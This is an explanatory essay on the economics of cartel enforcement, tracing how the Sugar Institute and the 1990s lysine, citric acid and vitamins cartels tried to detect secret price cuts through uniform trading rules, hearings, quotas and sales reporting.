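# How cartels used self-reported sales, audits and compensation to catch secret cheating

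## Why secret price cuts threaten a cartel

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices up or output down. Most countries now forbid cartels, so a member cannot sue another for breaking the agreement, and the members have to enforce it themselves. The main threat they face from one another is the secret price cut, a discount that one member gives a customer without the others' knowledge. The discount can be a lower price or better terms, such as longer credit or cheaper freight.

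Four cartels left unusually good evidence of how firms tried to stop secret price cuts. The Sugar Institute, an association of American refiners that operated from 1928 to 1936, relied on uniform trading rules, without quotas (the tonnage or market share allotted to each member) or compensation between members. The lysine, citric acid and vitamins cartels of the 1990s used both. Their members reported their own sales, and those that sold more than their quotas owed compensation to those that sold less than theirs.

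### The gain from undercutting

Suppose five firms each sell 20,000 tons a year of a chemical that costs $1,000 a ton to make. If they compete, the price settles at $1,100 and each earns $2 million. They agree instead to charge $1,500, and each earns $10 million.

If one of the five firms secretly offers $1,450 instead of $1,500 to a few of its rivals' customers and wins 5,000 tons of new business, it earns $450 over cost on each of those tons. Its profit rises by $2.25 million, from $10 million to $12.25 million. Its four rivals lose $2.5 million between them, so the cartel as a whole earns $250,000 less. Each of the other four has the same incentive to cut its price. A firm that suspects the others of discounting also gains nothing by holding to $1,500, because it would only lose customers to them.

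This works only if the other firms don't notice the price cut. If the firm had announced $1,450 publicly, the other four would have matched it, customers would have had no reason to switch, and each firm would have earned $9 million instead of $10 million. American sugar refiners knew this from experience. When one of them announced a lower list price, the others always matched it, often within minutes. Buyers had learned to wait for this, so only a secret discount could take a customer from another refiner.

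The threat of a price war makes cheating less attractive, but only in proportion to the chance of discovery. Suppose the rivals discover the cheating at the end of the year and go back to $1,100 for one year. The cheat then loses $8 million, against a gain of $2.25 million. Ignoring the delay, cheating therefore pays if the chance of discovery is below about 28 percent. A two-year war lowers that threshold to 14 percent, but even a very long war won't deter cheating if the chance of discovery is close to zero.

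### Detection comes before punishment

The economist George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) made secret price cuts central to the study of cartels. Stigler argued that enforcement "consists basically of detecting significant deviations from the agreed-upon prices." Once rivals know of a discount, they can match it, which removes the reason for offering it. A cartel that detects cuts slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive level, where cheating earns little, or limit itself to the parts of the market it can police.

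In Stigler's analysis, a rival is more likely to discover secret discounts when more customers receive them. If the chance that a rival hears of any one discount is p, the chance that it hears of at least one among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 percent, a firm that gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is practically certain. A cheating firm will therefore cut prices for a few large buyers rather than many small ones. Stigler predicted that collusion would often hold against small buyers even where it failed against large ones.

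Large buyers are unreliable informants about secret price cuts. A buyer may reveal a discount to get another seller to match it, but it soon learns that disclosure ends the discount. Buyers also invent offers to see how sellers respond. A seller accused of cutting prices will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate. This leaves the cartel with circumstantial evidence, chiefly the movement of customers from one seller to another, but customers switch for many reasons.

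*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the difficulty of detecting secret price cuts to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20 may just have been unlucky. If he loses 400 in 1,000 instead of the expected 300, he will eventually conclude that the die is unfair and leave, but by then he will have lost many rounds.

Stigler calculated that secret price cuts are harder to detect when a market has few buyers and they often switch suppliers. He assumed that a firm suspects a rival only if the firm loses more old customers than usual and that rival gains more than its usual share of them, each by at least one standard deviation. Both would happen by chance about one time in ten. With five sellers and 20 buyers, 95 percent of whom normally return to their usual supplier, a price-cutter could take from each rival extra business worth 11.4 percent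 of a firm's average sales without arousing suspicion. With 400 buyers the figure falls to 1.9 percent, because random movements between suppliers largely cancel out. With 20 buyers, only 80 percent of whom normally return, it rises to 18.7 percent.

### Price wars without a cheat

Two decades later, Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) modeled the problem formally. In the model, each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not the other firms' output or the random swings in demand, so it cannot tell directly whether a low price comes from overproduction or weak demand. The firms agree in advance on a trigger price. While the market price stays at or above the trigger, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price falls below it, they all switch for a fixed time to the larger output they would choose without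 an agreement, and everyone's profits drop. A firm that produces a little extra earns more now but makes such a price war more likely, and the agreement holds only if the expected loss offsets the gain. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work this out, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms cannot agree to overlook these low prices, because only the threat of a price war keeps them from cheating.

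Cartels remain at risk of price wars when members cannot tell whether others are secretly cutting prices. In *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, a study of 41 international cartels that the European Commission fined, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) write that these wars reduce trust as well as profit. They argue that cartel members collect and share information to avoid this damage.

### Buyers who bargain in private

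In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, so they all know at the same moment that a price war has begun. Economists call this public monitoring. Green and Porter note that firms need a variable they can all observe in order to act together. But many industrial markets have none. A feed mill or a soft-drink manufacturer, for example, negotiates privately with each supplier, so the other suppliers don't see the price.

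Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) pointed out that the classic accounts differ in what firms can observe. In Green and Porter's model, the price is public and quantities are private, while in the setting Stigler described, firms know each other's quantities but not each other's prices. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, concluded that neither prices nor quantities were public in the lysine and citric acid markets. Under such private monitoring, each firm sees only its own price and sales and must infer what the others did. A firm that loses orders then has evidence that no other firm has. If it retaliates with a price cut, a rival that saw nothing wrong will lose orders too, and may well mistake the retaliation for cheating.

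Members of the lysine cartel had difficulty telling whether falling sales were a sign of cheating. Lysine is an amino acid that feed mills add to cereals, and soybean meal, which contains it naturally, can take its place. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2000) described how mills recalculated their recipes by computer whenever ingredient prices moved, so demand for lysine rose and fell with the price of soybeans. A producer might therefore lose sales because a rival had secretly cut its prices or because a good harvest had made soybeans cheaper. The members also disagreed about the size of the market. In September 1994 the European arm of Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain and oilseed processor, proposed cutting the group's European sales for the year from 91,400 to 80,000 tons. The European subsidiary of the Japanese producer Ajinomoto agreed,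 citing cheap soybean meal, but the two Korean producers replied that 80,000 tons was far too little.

An executive could not always vouch for his own firm either, because firms sometimes really did have the disobedient subordinates Stigler mentioned. In April 1993 ADM told Ajinomoto that its sales people tended to be very competitive and would cut prices unless the producers kept firm control of them.

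The aftermath of the first worldwide lysine price agreement looks broadly consistent with the theory. In June 1992 ADM and the two Japanese producers agreed to raise the North American price from $0.70 a pound to $1.05 by October and, if they could agree on how to divide sales, to $1.20 by the end of the year. Prices rose in some regions but not in others, and the producers blamed each other for breaking the agreement. By June 1993 they were trying to establish a price of $0.81. According to the European Commission, the producers themselves thought their failure to agree on volumes had helped bring back low prices and prolong them. These events do not show who cheated or by how much. ADM had also lost contact with the others for a time in November 1992, which probably made matters worse.

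Stigler thought that fixing market shares was probably the most efficient defence against secret price cuts, provided that firms could inspect each other's output and had a formula for redistributing gains and losses when a firm departed from its share. A firm has no reason to steal a customer if it must hand back the profit. But the arrangement may require payments between firms, and it leaves "indelible traces in the output records," both of which are drawbacks for firms that have to hide from the law.

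### The four cartels

Fourteen firms with nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States founded the Sugar Institute in December 1927. It lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled most of its practices illegal. Its members agreed on how to sell sugar, down to credit terms and delivery dates, but their written agreement did not set the basic price or each firm's market share.

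The lysine cartel began as an understanding between Ajinomoto and Kyowa of Japan and Sewon of Korea, which the Commission could prove from July 1990. ADM and the Korean firm Cheil joined in 1992, and the cartel ended in June 1995. It fixed prices and sales quotas in tons, but the firms were slow to agree on the quotas. Harrington and Skrzypacz report that the firms agreed on a 1992 allocation of 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto and 48,000 for ADM. According to the Commission, this was a proposal that the four Asian producers discussed in July 1992 without reaching agreement, and all five firms accepted a common scheme only in March 1994.

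Citric acid is used mainly in food, drinks and detergents. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001*, ADM, Haarmann & Reimer (a subsidiary of the German group Bayer) and the Swiss firms Hoffmann-La Roche and Jungbunzlauer ran a citric acid cartel from March 1991 to May 1995. Cerestar Bioproducts of the Netherlands joined in May 1992. The members set quotas as market shares and agreed to abolish discounts for all but the five largest customers, an exception that fits Stigler's prediction about large buyers.

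The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2001) in the vitamins case covered separate cartels for several vitamins, with Hoffmann-La Roche at the centre. The cartels for vitamins A and E ran from 1989 to 1999, and their main members were Hoffmann-La Roche, BASF of Germany and Rhône-Poulenc of France. These cartels also used quotas, and members met every quarter to compare their actual shares with the agreed ones.

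### What the evidence consists of

The evidence on these cartels exists only because the authorities caught them. Stigler warned that a conspiracy is less likely to be noticed if it keeps price-cutting under control, so the record probably makes cartels look more quarrelsome than they are.

The best source on the Sugar Institute is a set of private notes by Louis Placé, vice president of the McCahan refinery in Philadelphia. He attended the Institute's meetings and wrote more than 500 single-spaced pages between January 1929 and mid-1930, covering both the formal business and the informal talk afterwards. Only about six McCahan executives read the notes, which are very frank and even show that the president of American, the largest refiner, committed perjury. They are good evidence of what refiners accused each other of and why they acted as they did. But they cover only a year and a half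 of the Institute's eight years, from the perspective of one mid-sized firm, and they omit any discounts Placé didn't hear about.

The Commission's decisions cover the cartels from beginning to end, with dates, tonnages and prices. Much of this information comes from the members, who could get lower fines by cooperating. Ajinomoto came forward in July 1996, immediately after the Commission published its leniency terms. Sewon handed over minutes of meetings, while Cheil, which had no complete records, interviewed the employees who had attended. These recollections and documents come from firms with a stake in the outcome, but several firms' accounts can be compared, and ADM did not substantially contest the facts in lysine. Times Higher Education's *Competition* (2006) reported that the European courts upheld the findings in lysine, and FoodNavigator-USA's *European Court upholds fines for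 citric acid cartel* (2006) reported the same for citric acid.

In a cartel decision, the European Commission rules on whether the firms agreed. Cheil argued that when it accepted a quota of 17,000 tons in March 1994, it had already decided to expand its capacity to 40,000 tons and knew that it would not comply. The Commission replied that hidden intentions were irrelevant. That is sound law, but it means a quota recorded in a decision does not prove that the member meant to keep to it.

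The third kind of source, recordings, exists only for lysine. From 4 November 1992 Mark Whitacre, the president of ADM's BioProducts Division, worked with the FBI, which gathered hundreds of hours of audio and video tape, including recordings of cartel meetings. The tapes preserve the threats and the bargaining in the speakers' own words, and they do not depend on memory or on a wish for leniency. They begin after the meetings of June and October 1992 at which ADM came to terms with the other producers, and the Asian producers often met without ADM. A tape of an executive reading out his firm's sales also proves only that he gave the figure, and checking whether it was true requires the firm's books.

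## The Sugar Institute's trading rules and its hearings on alleged cheating

American sugar refiners changed their prices in what the trade called moves. A refiner would announce an increase in its basis price, the price of ordinary granulated sugar, usually from the next day. Until then customers could order at the old price, and most ordered a month's supply. The increase held only if every other refiner announced the same one, because nobody would pay more for identical sugar. A price cut took effect at once, but buyers with a month's supply to order had good reason to wait for the other refiners to match it, so only secret discounts won customers.

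Before the Sugar Institute, ten of the fifteen refiners gave secret discounts. In *United States v. Sugar Institute* (1934), Judge Mack found that the discounts went mainly to large buyers but followed no system, and that even large customers often went without. Refiners had to keep a concession secret because every customer demanded it once it became known. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), at least 30 percent of the refiners' sugar was sold with a secret concession in 1927. Many published list prices had become purely nominal.

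### The Code of Ethics

In January 1928 the Institute adopted a Code of Ethics. According to *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999), the code was meant to make price cuts easier to detect. Its first principle was that refiners should abolish all discrimination between customers and sell "only upon open prices and terms publicly announced." The refiners had announced their prices for years, and each could still set whatever price it liked. But the U.S. Supreme Court found that the code imposed a new duty on each refiner to keep to its announced price and terms until it publicly announced a change.

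According to the Code, if a special allowance becomes known, all customers will ask for it, and the refiner must then grant it to everyone or withdraw it. An allowance for everyone is just a lower price and "should frankly take the form of a price reduction." The Code therefore condemned a long list of allowances, including late billing, cash discounts for customers who paid late, and brokers' commissions that ended up with the buyer. It also ruled out quantity discounts, so Coca-Cola had to pay the same price as a small grocer.

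Uniform contract terms make it easier for a cartel to detect hidden discounts. Suppose one refiner charges a higher price than another but allows more time to pay and includes cheaper freight. A rival would have to put a value on each term to know whether the refiner is giving a hidden discount. If all contracts must have the same terms, any difference is a violation, whatever its value.

The Code was only a few pages long, and the Institute supplemented it with rulings called Code Interpretations. These held, for example, that a 30-day contract ended on the thirtieth day rather than on the same date in the next month, that a refiner could entertain a broker, and that it could not sell damaged sugar under a price guarantee. Members cited earlier rulings as precedents. California and Hawaiian (C&H), a large West Coast refiner, doubted that the Interpretations were binding, since the Justice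 Department had approved only the Code. The Institute's lawyer replied that even national laws need courts to interpret them.

The Institute had to drop some rules that failed. Under the refiners' custom of repricing, a customer who ordered in the morning got any price cut announced that afternoon. The Institute tried to stop this as a departure from announced prices. It also asked refiners to announce changes by three o'clock on the day before they took effect. According to Mack, buyers then held back their orders until after three in case the price fell, and once a refiner had announced a cut for the next day, nobody bought anything more that day. In August 1928 the Institute allowed repricing within the day.

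### Five ways to hide a discount

Placé's notes and the trial record show how refiners could use almost any term of sale to disguise a lower price. In the simplest case, a refiner could send a favoured customer good sugar but invoice it as damaged, because sugar that has got wet or frozen sells for less. The Institute required a report on every sale of damaged sugar, giving the amount, place, reason and price, and circulated it to all members. A refiner could still lie, but it had to give all its rivals false details about a specific shipment.

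Refiners could also cut prices through credit terms. Customers who paid cash got a 2 percent discount, and refiners varied the number of days within which a payment counted as cash. With sugar at $5 per hundred pounds, the discount was worth 10 cents. Distributors worked on a margin of 5 or 10 cents a bag, so a wholesaler that could pay late and still take the discount had a large advantage over its competitors. The Institute fixed the period at seven days for everyone.

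Storage caused more trouble. Refiners kept much of their sugar in rented warehouses near their customers. Many of the warehouse owners were also brokers, who found buyers for the refiners and earned a commission on each sale. A broker could undercharge a customer for storage, and the refiner could repay him by routing a direct order through him, so that he earned a commission for doing nothing. In other versions that Mack describes, a refiner might pay a wholesaler to store sugar that the wholesaler had bought for itself, or a customer with its own warehouse might take sugar out, wait for the price to fall, and only then report the withdrawal.

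At first the Institute prohibited only storage in customers' warehouses. Refiners then began to use brokers' warehouses, and in May 1929 the Institute prohibited those too. Each firm in the trade now had to choose whether to be a broker, a warehouse owner or a buyer of sugar, because the refiners refused to deal with any that combined these roles. A refiner also had to give the others notice before it used a new warehouse, 48 hours at first and later six days, so that they could object.

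The fourth rule limited how long customers could delay delivery. A customer that bought on a move didn't have to take all its sugar at once, and a refiner could favour it by letting it wait beyond the agreed date. The customer saved on storage and interest. If the price had risen in the meantime, it also got sugar at the old, lower price, which its competitors could no longer get. The Institute told refiners to make customers take their sugar within 30 days. Members reported how much each still had to deliver, so that the others could see who was falling behind.

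Freight was the hardest to control. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, regulated railway rates, but many barge and truck rates were negotiable, and a refiner could pass a private bargain on to a customer. The Institute had members register every private charter of a vessel, and it asked shippers to charge all customers the same and to promise in writing not to give rebates. It also required refiners to charge customers the rail rate even when the sugar went by water, but this didn't last because water was so much cheaper. The Institute then allowed lower rates for small quantities, and refiners used the exception to make secret concessions. In 1929 they all changed to delivered prices. Each refiner quoted one price for sugar in a given city, freight included, and refused to sell at the refinery gate, so customers no longer had a freight bill on which to receive a discount.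 According to Placé's notes, the refiners worked out the rates together in several meetings in one week in April, though they presented the change as a series of independent decisions.

### What uniformity cost the refiners

A single seller of sugar would have charged lower prices to customers that could buy elsewhere. The refiners gave up such price differences. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, moved all its purchases to foreign suppliers. The grocery chain A&P, denied a quantity discount, threatened to refine its own sugar. The threat was somewhat credible because Arbuckle Brothers, a sugar packer, had started refining in 1898 after American, the largest refiner, refused it such a discount.

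The Institute also refused to let some large buyers in Buffalo take delivery by barge, which suited their plants better, even if they paid the much higher rail rate. It feared that barge deliveries would give refiners an opportunity for secret discounts. After the change to delivered prices, refiners took over much of the barge traffic that customers and brokers had organised. Between 1928 and 1931 the refiners' own barge shipments rose by 400 percent, while customers' fell by two-thirds. Government lawyers told the U.S. Supreme Court that sugar could have reached Cleveland for 13 cents less than the freight in the delivered price, and Chicago for 23 cents less. These figures, presumably per hundred pounds, come from one side of a lawsuit.

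The rules also ended contracts for more than 30 days ahead and largely ended tolling, in which the customer supplies raw sugar and pays the refiner to process it. The 30-day limit was meant to prevent discounts, but it also forced customers that had ordered too much to take the sugar anyway, and they sold the surplus to other buyers at 5 to 20 cents below the refiners' price.

Placé accepted such losses willingly. He didn't want differences in loading costs to affect the price, and he wrote to the Institute that refiners with cheaper loading "can pocket the profits."

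### Limits on quality

Another explanation for these rules is that they limited competition on service. Firms that have stopped competing on price often compete by offering better service, which can use up the profit the higher price was meant to bring. Many of the Institute's rules set the worse service as the common standard. Customers got seven days to pay instead of 14, and the refiners halved the number of towns in which they kept stocks. On this explanation, the rules raised profits directly, whether or not they made cheating easier to detect.

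The two economists accept that this was part of the purpose, but they don't think it was the whole purpose. Neither a ban on quantity discounts nor a refusal to deal with shippers that keep their rates secret limits quality. The refiners also didn't limit the number of sugar grades, although small refineries found it costly to pack so many. Above all, Placé and his colleagues talked constantly in private about ending discrimination between customers, which has little to do with the average level of service.

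The court record gives some support to both readings. Mack found that one "very real motive" for the storage rules was to assure the refiners, "distrustful of one another," that none could use storage to hide a concession. But he also concluded that the refiners wanted to improve their finances by limiting contract terms in general. The quality explanation is most convincing for the local stocks, because the refiners had an obvious interest in saving the cost of keeping them, which government lawyers put at more than $2.5 million a year.

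### Giving notice

The Institute's executive committee met every week, and its board about once a month. Much of their business concerned changes that members planned. A refiner had to tell the others before it introduced a new private brand (sugar packed under a grocery chain's own label, often at a lower price) or changed its terms of trade. It could also depart from an Institute rule if it announced this first. The Justice Department claimed that this required at least 15 days' notice, but the two economists found no other evidence for that figure.

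The government alleged that refiners also had to report changes in the basis price to the Institute before telling their customers. Mack rejected this and found that they told the trade first. Advance notice would have added little, since the moves system already ensured that other refiners would match a price cut before it won much business. Notice mattered more for changes in credit or freight, which might go undetected for weeks.

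Advance notice took away the head start that makes cheating profitable. If the other refiners could match a lower freight rate on the day it began, the refiner introducing it would win no customers from them, so it would go ahead only if it still wanted the lower rate when everyone had it. Giving notice therefore also showed the others that a refiner wasn't trying to take their business. In March 1930 the representative of Godchaux, a Louisiana refiner, praised Savannah for giving notice the previous autumn, when it needed to change its methods to meet competition. Savannah had waited for a board meeting and explained the problem before telling the public, and nobody retaliated. He complained that other refiners had recently announced "revolutionary" changes without warning and had provoked angry announcements in return.

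A refiner could also use a notice as a threat. Imperial, a Texas refiner, objected to the number of private brands that its neighbour Texas City was selling and said it might have to "meet the competition." Three months later it told the Institute that it would pack private brands itself. Texas City protested that it had given up two of its own in the meantime.

### Accusations and evidence

When a refiner suspected another of breaking a rule, it usually raised the matter at a meeting. The accused firm's representative answered, and the other refiners formed a view. From May 1929, an Enforcement Committee of senior officials from several refiners also made rulings, mainly on brokers and warehouses. Government lawyers later told the U.S. Supreme Court that the Institute had held "more or less formal trials" of its members.

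In March 1929 American accused Federal, a refiner in Yonkers, of secretly cutting prices by loading customers' barges free of charge. Both firms sold sugar "f.o.b.," or free on board. American argued that in the sugar trade this had always meant that the refiner brought the sugar within reach of the vessel's tackle and the vessel paid for loading. Several people confirmed that this was the custom. Federal replied that "free on board" literally meant loaded at no charge, and that American was describing a different term, "free alongside." The firms agreed that Federal had loaded barges free and disagreed only about whether the rules allowed it. Federal may have believed that everyone did the same, in which case a price war would have punished a misunderstanding.

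Many accusations had innocent explanations. Late deliveries resulted from a shortage of barges or trouble with the vacuum pans in which refiners boil sugar. In one case an investigator reported a concession on a large quantity of powdered sugar, but the refiner had actually made it on a single barrel of caked sugar. Sometimes a clerk had made out the wrong invoice.

The hearings could also clear a firm that its accusers still believed was guilty. Edgar, a large Detroit firm, stored sugar as well as selling it, so refiners were not supposed to supply the firm. In March 1930 an Institute investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show that Godchaux had done so. Placé examined the invoice after the meeting and concluded it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping. He had no doubt that Edgar would eventually sell the 20 carloads of sugar in question, but he thought Godchaux "too clever" to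 leave such evidence behind. A week later the Institute told all the refiners that there had been an error.

A refiner that retaliated without first convincing the others could itself be accused. In November 1929 Godchaux refused to let the Institute audit its stocks until Colonial, another Louisiana refiner, stopped storing sugar with customers and supplied its figures. The other members said that Godchaux had no right to break the rules secretly, whatever Colonial had done. If it wanted to meet Colonial's competition, it had to do so openly, as Savannah had done.

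### What happened to firms that cheated

Placé's notes record many cases of actual cheating. Spreckels, the successor to Federal, overpaid truckers who then did a few hours' free work for certain customers. It also won a Detroit chain store's business from National with a secret concession. Colonial gave large buyers a rebate of six cents. In Tampa, refiners gave credit by accepting post-dated checks. Godchaux guaranteed a customer's price on sugar sent by barge and agreed not to trace the barge's movements. Texas City accepted a 42-day contract, and its owner was embarrassed enough to offer to dismiss his three top executives.

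Refiners accused of cheating usually went unpunished. Once the facts were clear, the refiner confessed, justified itself or, most often, blamed a broker. It then stopped the practice, and the others let the matter drop. The Institute had no power to fine a member and, as Genesove and Mullin point out, could expel one only by a two-thirds vote of the directors present. Embarrassment was one of its few sanctions. According to government lawyers, after one member announced that it would absorb certain railway charges, the Institute obtained a written apology from it and sent copies to all the other members.

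Embarrassment worked less well when the accusers had done the same thing. Arbuckle once volunteered, to prove a point, that it had knowingly sold sugar to a dummy company acting for Edgar. One of National's representatives jumped up and said he could not belong to an organisation whose members "brazenly" admitted such violations. Placé then saw him exchange glances with his colleague and calm down at once, and concluded that National had been selling to Edgar too.

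If a refiner broke a rule repeatedly or openly, the others generally did the same. When one firm charged the lower barge rate for sugar that went by rail, its competitors lowered their rail rates to the same level. When the Pacific refiners gave a freight allowance on certain contracts, American announced the same allowance. When Arbuckle stopped following the Institute's sugar standards for a while, National and Pennsylvania stopped too. Placé threatened to stop enforcing the 30-day limit against McCahan's customers if other refiners didn't enforce it against theirs, and he later stopped. For a short time, the refiners agreed that each of them could take as long to deliver as the slowest one needed.

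These responses nearly always involved only the rule that the other firm had broken. A refiner that found a competitor cheating on freight could also have retaliated with longer credit, more private brands or a lower basis price. A threat to use all of these would have been a stronger deterrent, but members hardly ever made such a threat.

In the South, unlike elsewhere, refiners broke many rules at once, and in June 1929 an investigator reported that the Code was "dead in the water" in Texas. C&H refused to discuss the violations in Texas one at a time and threatened to ask for the entire Code to be suspended there. In the Southeast, Savannah wanted to leave the Institute so that it could compete with Hershey, a non-member refiner in Cuba. The others persuaded it to stay by allowing members to ignore the rules when they competed with Hershey, provided that they told the Institute which competitor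 they were meeting and where.

One threat outside the South also went beyond matching. In March 1929, before C&H had joined, its president suspected that eastern refiners were not enforcing the 30-day limit. Genesove and Mullin quote Placé's report that he would "break the price" if he found that C&H had sold less than its share. The president was threatening to cut the price of sugar over a complaint about delivery dates.

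### Why the refiners punished so lightly

Part of the explanation is that brokers made most of the sales. A broker received a fixed commission on each sale and often worked for only one refiner. If he used a secret discount to take a customer from another firm, he kept the whole commission, while the industry bore any damage to the agreement. There were also far more brokers than refiners. According to Mack, the Institute's members used 1,360 of them between 1928 and 1931, so one broker's cheating was unlikely to bring down the price. Brokers therefore had stronger reasons to cheat than the refiners they worked for, which made it hard to know whom to punish. A refiner that wanted to cheat could let its broker do it and then deny knowing about it.

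The Institute made brokers promise to uphold the Code, and refiners stopped using those that broke it, though each firm tended to protect its own brokers. A disqualified broker could not apply for reinstatement himself and had to find a member willing to apply for him.

Brokers also made a price war harder to manage. To wage the temporary price wars of Green and Porter's model, the refiners would have had to tell hundreds of salesmen to follow the Code one month, take any business they could get the next, and then return to rules that cost them commissions. Refiners had trouble controlling even their own employees, and one moved the enforcement of delivery dates from its sales department to a separate office.

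Matching was easier to organise, and it could also deter cheating on most of the rules. It works poorly against secret price cuts, because a refiner can win a large order by undercutting its rivals by a fraction of a cent, and it loses almost nothing if they later match the cut. Rules usually leave less room for such small steps. A refiner either charges rail customers the barge rate or it doesn't, and once its rivals do the same, it loses the customers it gained and earns less from its old ones.

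### How this differs from the theory

In Green and Porter's model, nobody cheats, so every price war punishes firms that have done nothing wrong. The refiners instead let some cheaters escape, or stop without a penalty, in exchange for seldom punishing a firm for an honest mistake or a shortage of barges.

They could do this because they had better information than the firms in Green and Porter's model, which see only the market price. An invoice or a broker's story could show who had given a discount and to whom. The sugar case shows that firms may be able to get such evidence by writing rules that make cheating visible and meeting often enough to discuss it. It doesn't refute Green and Porter's conclusions, which are about firms that lack this evidence.

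It is less clear what kept the refiners honest if they could usually cheat until someone noticed. Quick discovery may have left them little to gain. They may also have feared that too much cheating would bring down the agreement, as it nearly did in Texas. We can't tell from the notes, because they leave out any cheating that nobody discovered. Some of the matching may also not have been punishment. When one refiner openly lowered its freight rates, the others may have followed only to avoid losing business.

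The two economists nevertheless think the theory leaves out much of what the refiners did. It treats a cartel agreement as complete from the start, while the Institute was always interpreting its rules and closing loopholes. In the models that include communication, firms only report their past sales. The refiners also warned each other of their plans, argued about the meaning of "free on board" and explained their mistakes.

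Placé's notes offer little support for theorists' suggestion that frequent meetings could weaken a cartel. The theory is that if firms can always talk again, a cheat can persuade the others that a price war would hurt them too, so nobody will take the threat of one seriously. This would help to explain why the refiners punished cheating so lightly. But in the notes no firm withdraws a threat or bargains its way out of a punishment, and nobody suggests meeting less often.

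The refiners made little use of market shares, which play a large part in the theory. American twice proposed in 1929 to fix each firm's share of output, without success. The Institute's lawyer would not allow serious discussion of the subject. In nearly a hundred meetings, anyone treated a change in sales as a sign of cheating or a reason for compensation on only four occasions. On one, the members agreed that Colonial had lost so much business that they should find a way to let it catch up, but the notes record no further action. On another, they asked why Arbuckle was selling less than its usual share and decided that brokers were avoiding it because it was "too strict" about delivery dates.

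## How members reported their own sales

When a refiner's sales fell, it needed to know whether the whole industry was selling less or whether it was losing customers to a rival. Before the Sugar Institute, refiners had to guess. W. Edward Foster, the president of American, later testified that they had been "always moving around in the dark." They could get accurate figures for raw sugar imports from the Customs House, but they stored raw sugar for varying lengths of time, so imports were a poor guide to weekly production. According to Genesove and Mullin, only the Californian refiners Western and C&H told the leading trade journal how much sugar they had delivered, and the journal filled the gaps with estimates. Nobody published sales or deliveries for individual states.

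Firms that agree to share sales figures can break the agreement by withholding a report (nonreporting) or by filing a false one (misreporting). The other firms notice a missing report at once, but they need separate evidence of the firm's sales to detect a false one. The Sugar Institute had constant trouble with nonreporting and hardly any with misreporting.

### Production and deliveries, but not sales

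Each refiner sent the Institute its weekly production, stocks and deliveries, and the Institute sent back the totals. It also circulated deliveries and stocks for each state. The state figures may have been the most useful, because each refiner sold only in certain parts of the country and had known little about those markets beyond its own business. Once a month the Institute exchanged state delivery figures with the Domestic Sugar Bureau, an association mainly of beet sugar producers. Beet sugar was 14 percent of American consumption, so the refiners could not estimate demand without the Bureau's figures.

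Sales were a more sensitive subject than deliveries. Customers ordered about a month's supply on a move and took it gradually, so a secret discount affected orders immediately but deliveries only over the following weeks. Suppose a refiner usually gets 4 percent of the industry's business and books 30,000 bags on a move. If the industry booked 750,000 bags, the refiner has kept its share. If the industry booked a million, its share has dropped to 3 percent, and it has reason to suspect that someone is giving secret discounts. To identify who, it would need each rival's sales, but the Institute circulated only the total, and only for a time.

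### American's refusal

When the refiners planned the Institute in December 1927, they first proposed that members supply any report it demanded. Arbuckle refused. Its representative later testified that the firm would not agree in advance "to give anybody all the information they asked for." The by-laws therefore gave every member a veto, and no reporting plan bound a refiner that had not approved it. The two economists find this reasonable, since nobody could foresee what the Institute might ask for later, and the veto also gave each refiner something to bargain with.

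Several refiners reported their sales at first. In March 1929 the Institute's executive secretary, Judge Ballou, urged all refiners to report. C&H had just threatened to cut its price because it was unhappy with its share of sales. Ballou told the directors that proper sales figures would prevent any such "imaginary grievance." Foster answered that it was "no one's business" how much American or any other refiner sold on a move, and that American would supply nothing. American had taken this position from the start. National, Pennsylvania and Federal stopped reporting their sales.

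Two weeks later Ballou announced that he had sent statistics on the latest move only to refiners that had reported their own sales, and that any other refiner could have them on the same terms. Genesove and Mullin cite a model by the economist Xavier Vives in which such a rule works. In the model, no firm contributes if it can read the totals anyway, but firms will contribute if only contributors can read them and membership doesn't cost too much. But Vives assumes that no firm is large enough to influence the market by itself, and American had a quarter of the market.

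In April 1929, Louis Place complained in a memo that members had "arbitrarily assumed the right to refuse" statistics, and he proposed an executive with power to bind them all. The Institute's founders did part of what he wanted. They let the Statistics Committee decide which figures the Institute needed and declared its decisions binding, but they set no penalty for ignoring them. After this, refiners gradually agreed to report production, deliveries and stocks every week, but they still did not agree to report sales.

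C&H joined in September 1929 and reported its sales for a few months, but stopped in February 1930 because five other refiners were not reporting. When the directors discussed this in March, American, National and Arbuckle declared themselves "unalterably opposed" to reporting sales. C&H, Colonial, Spreckels and Place's own firm, McCahan, said they would report only if everyone did. The remaining eight refiners, which had held about 28 percent of the cane refiners' market in 1927, agreed to continue, and only they would receive the total. By the middle of May only four southern firms, Savannah, Henderson, Imperial and Texas City, were still reporting. Their combined share in 1927 had been 9 percent. The Institute gave up collecting sales figures.

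The rule meant to draw refiners in had a weakness. The reward for reporting was the reporters' combined sales, so each refiner that left made the total less useful to the rest and their own figures easier to work out. A refiner can subtract its own sales from the total. If fourteen others are reporting, it learns little about any one of them. If there are three others, all from the same region, it can make a good guess at each one's sales, and if there is only one, it knows the figure exactly.

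### Why the largest firms held back

If all fifteen refiners had reported their sales, Henderson, the smallest, would have given up information about 1 percent of the market and learned the total for the other 99, while American would have given up information about 25 percent. American also needed the total less than the others did, because its plants in five cities and sales in many parts of the country let it follow changes in the industry's sales from its own orders. C&H faced a similar trade once the three big eastern firms had refused. Its sales were a fairly exact guide to demand on the West Coast, and in return it would have learned only roughly what demand was in the East.

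Size does not explain every refusal. Federal was only the eleventh-largest member, and Colonial was smaller still. Other refiners had accused Colonial of breaking the rules, and it later admitted some of the violations. The two economists think it was probably trying to hide them. American owned a quarter of National's shares, so National's refusal may not have been entirely independent of American's.

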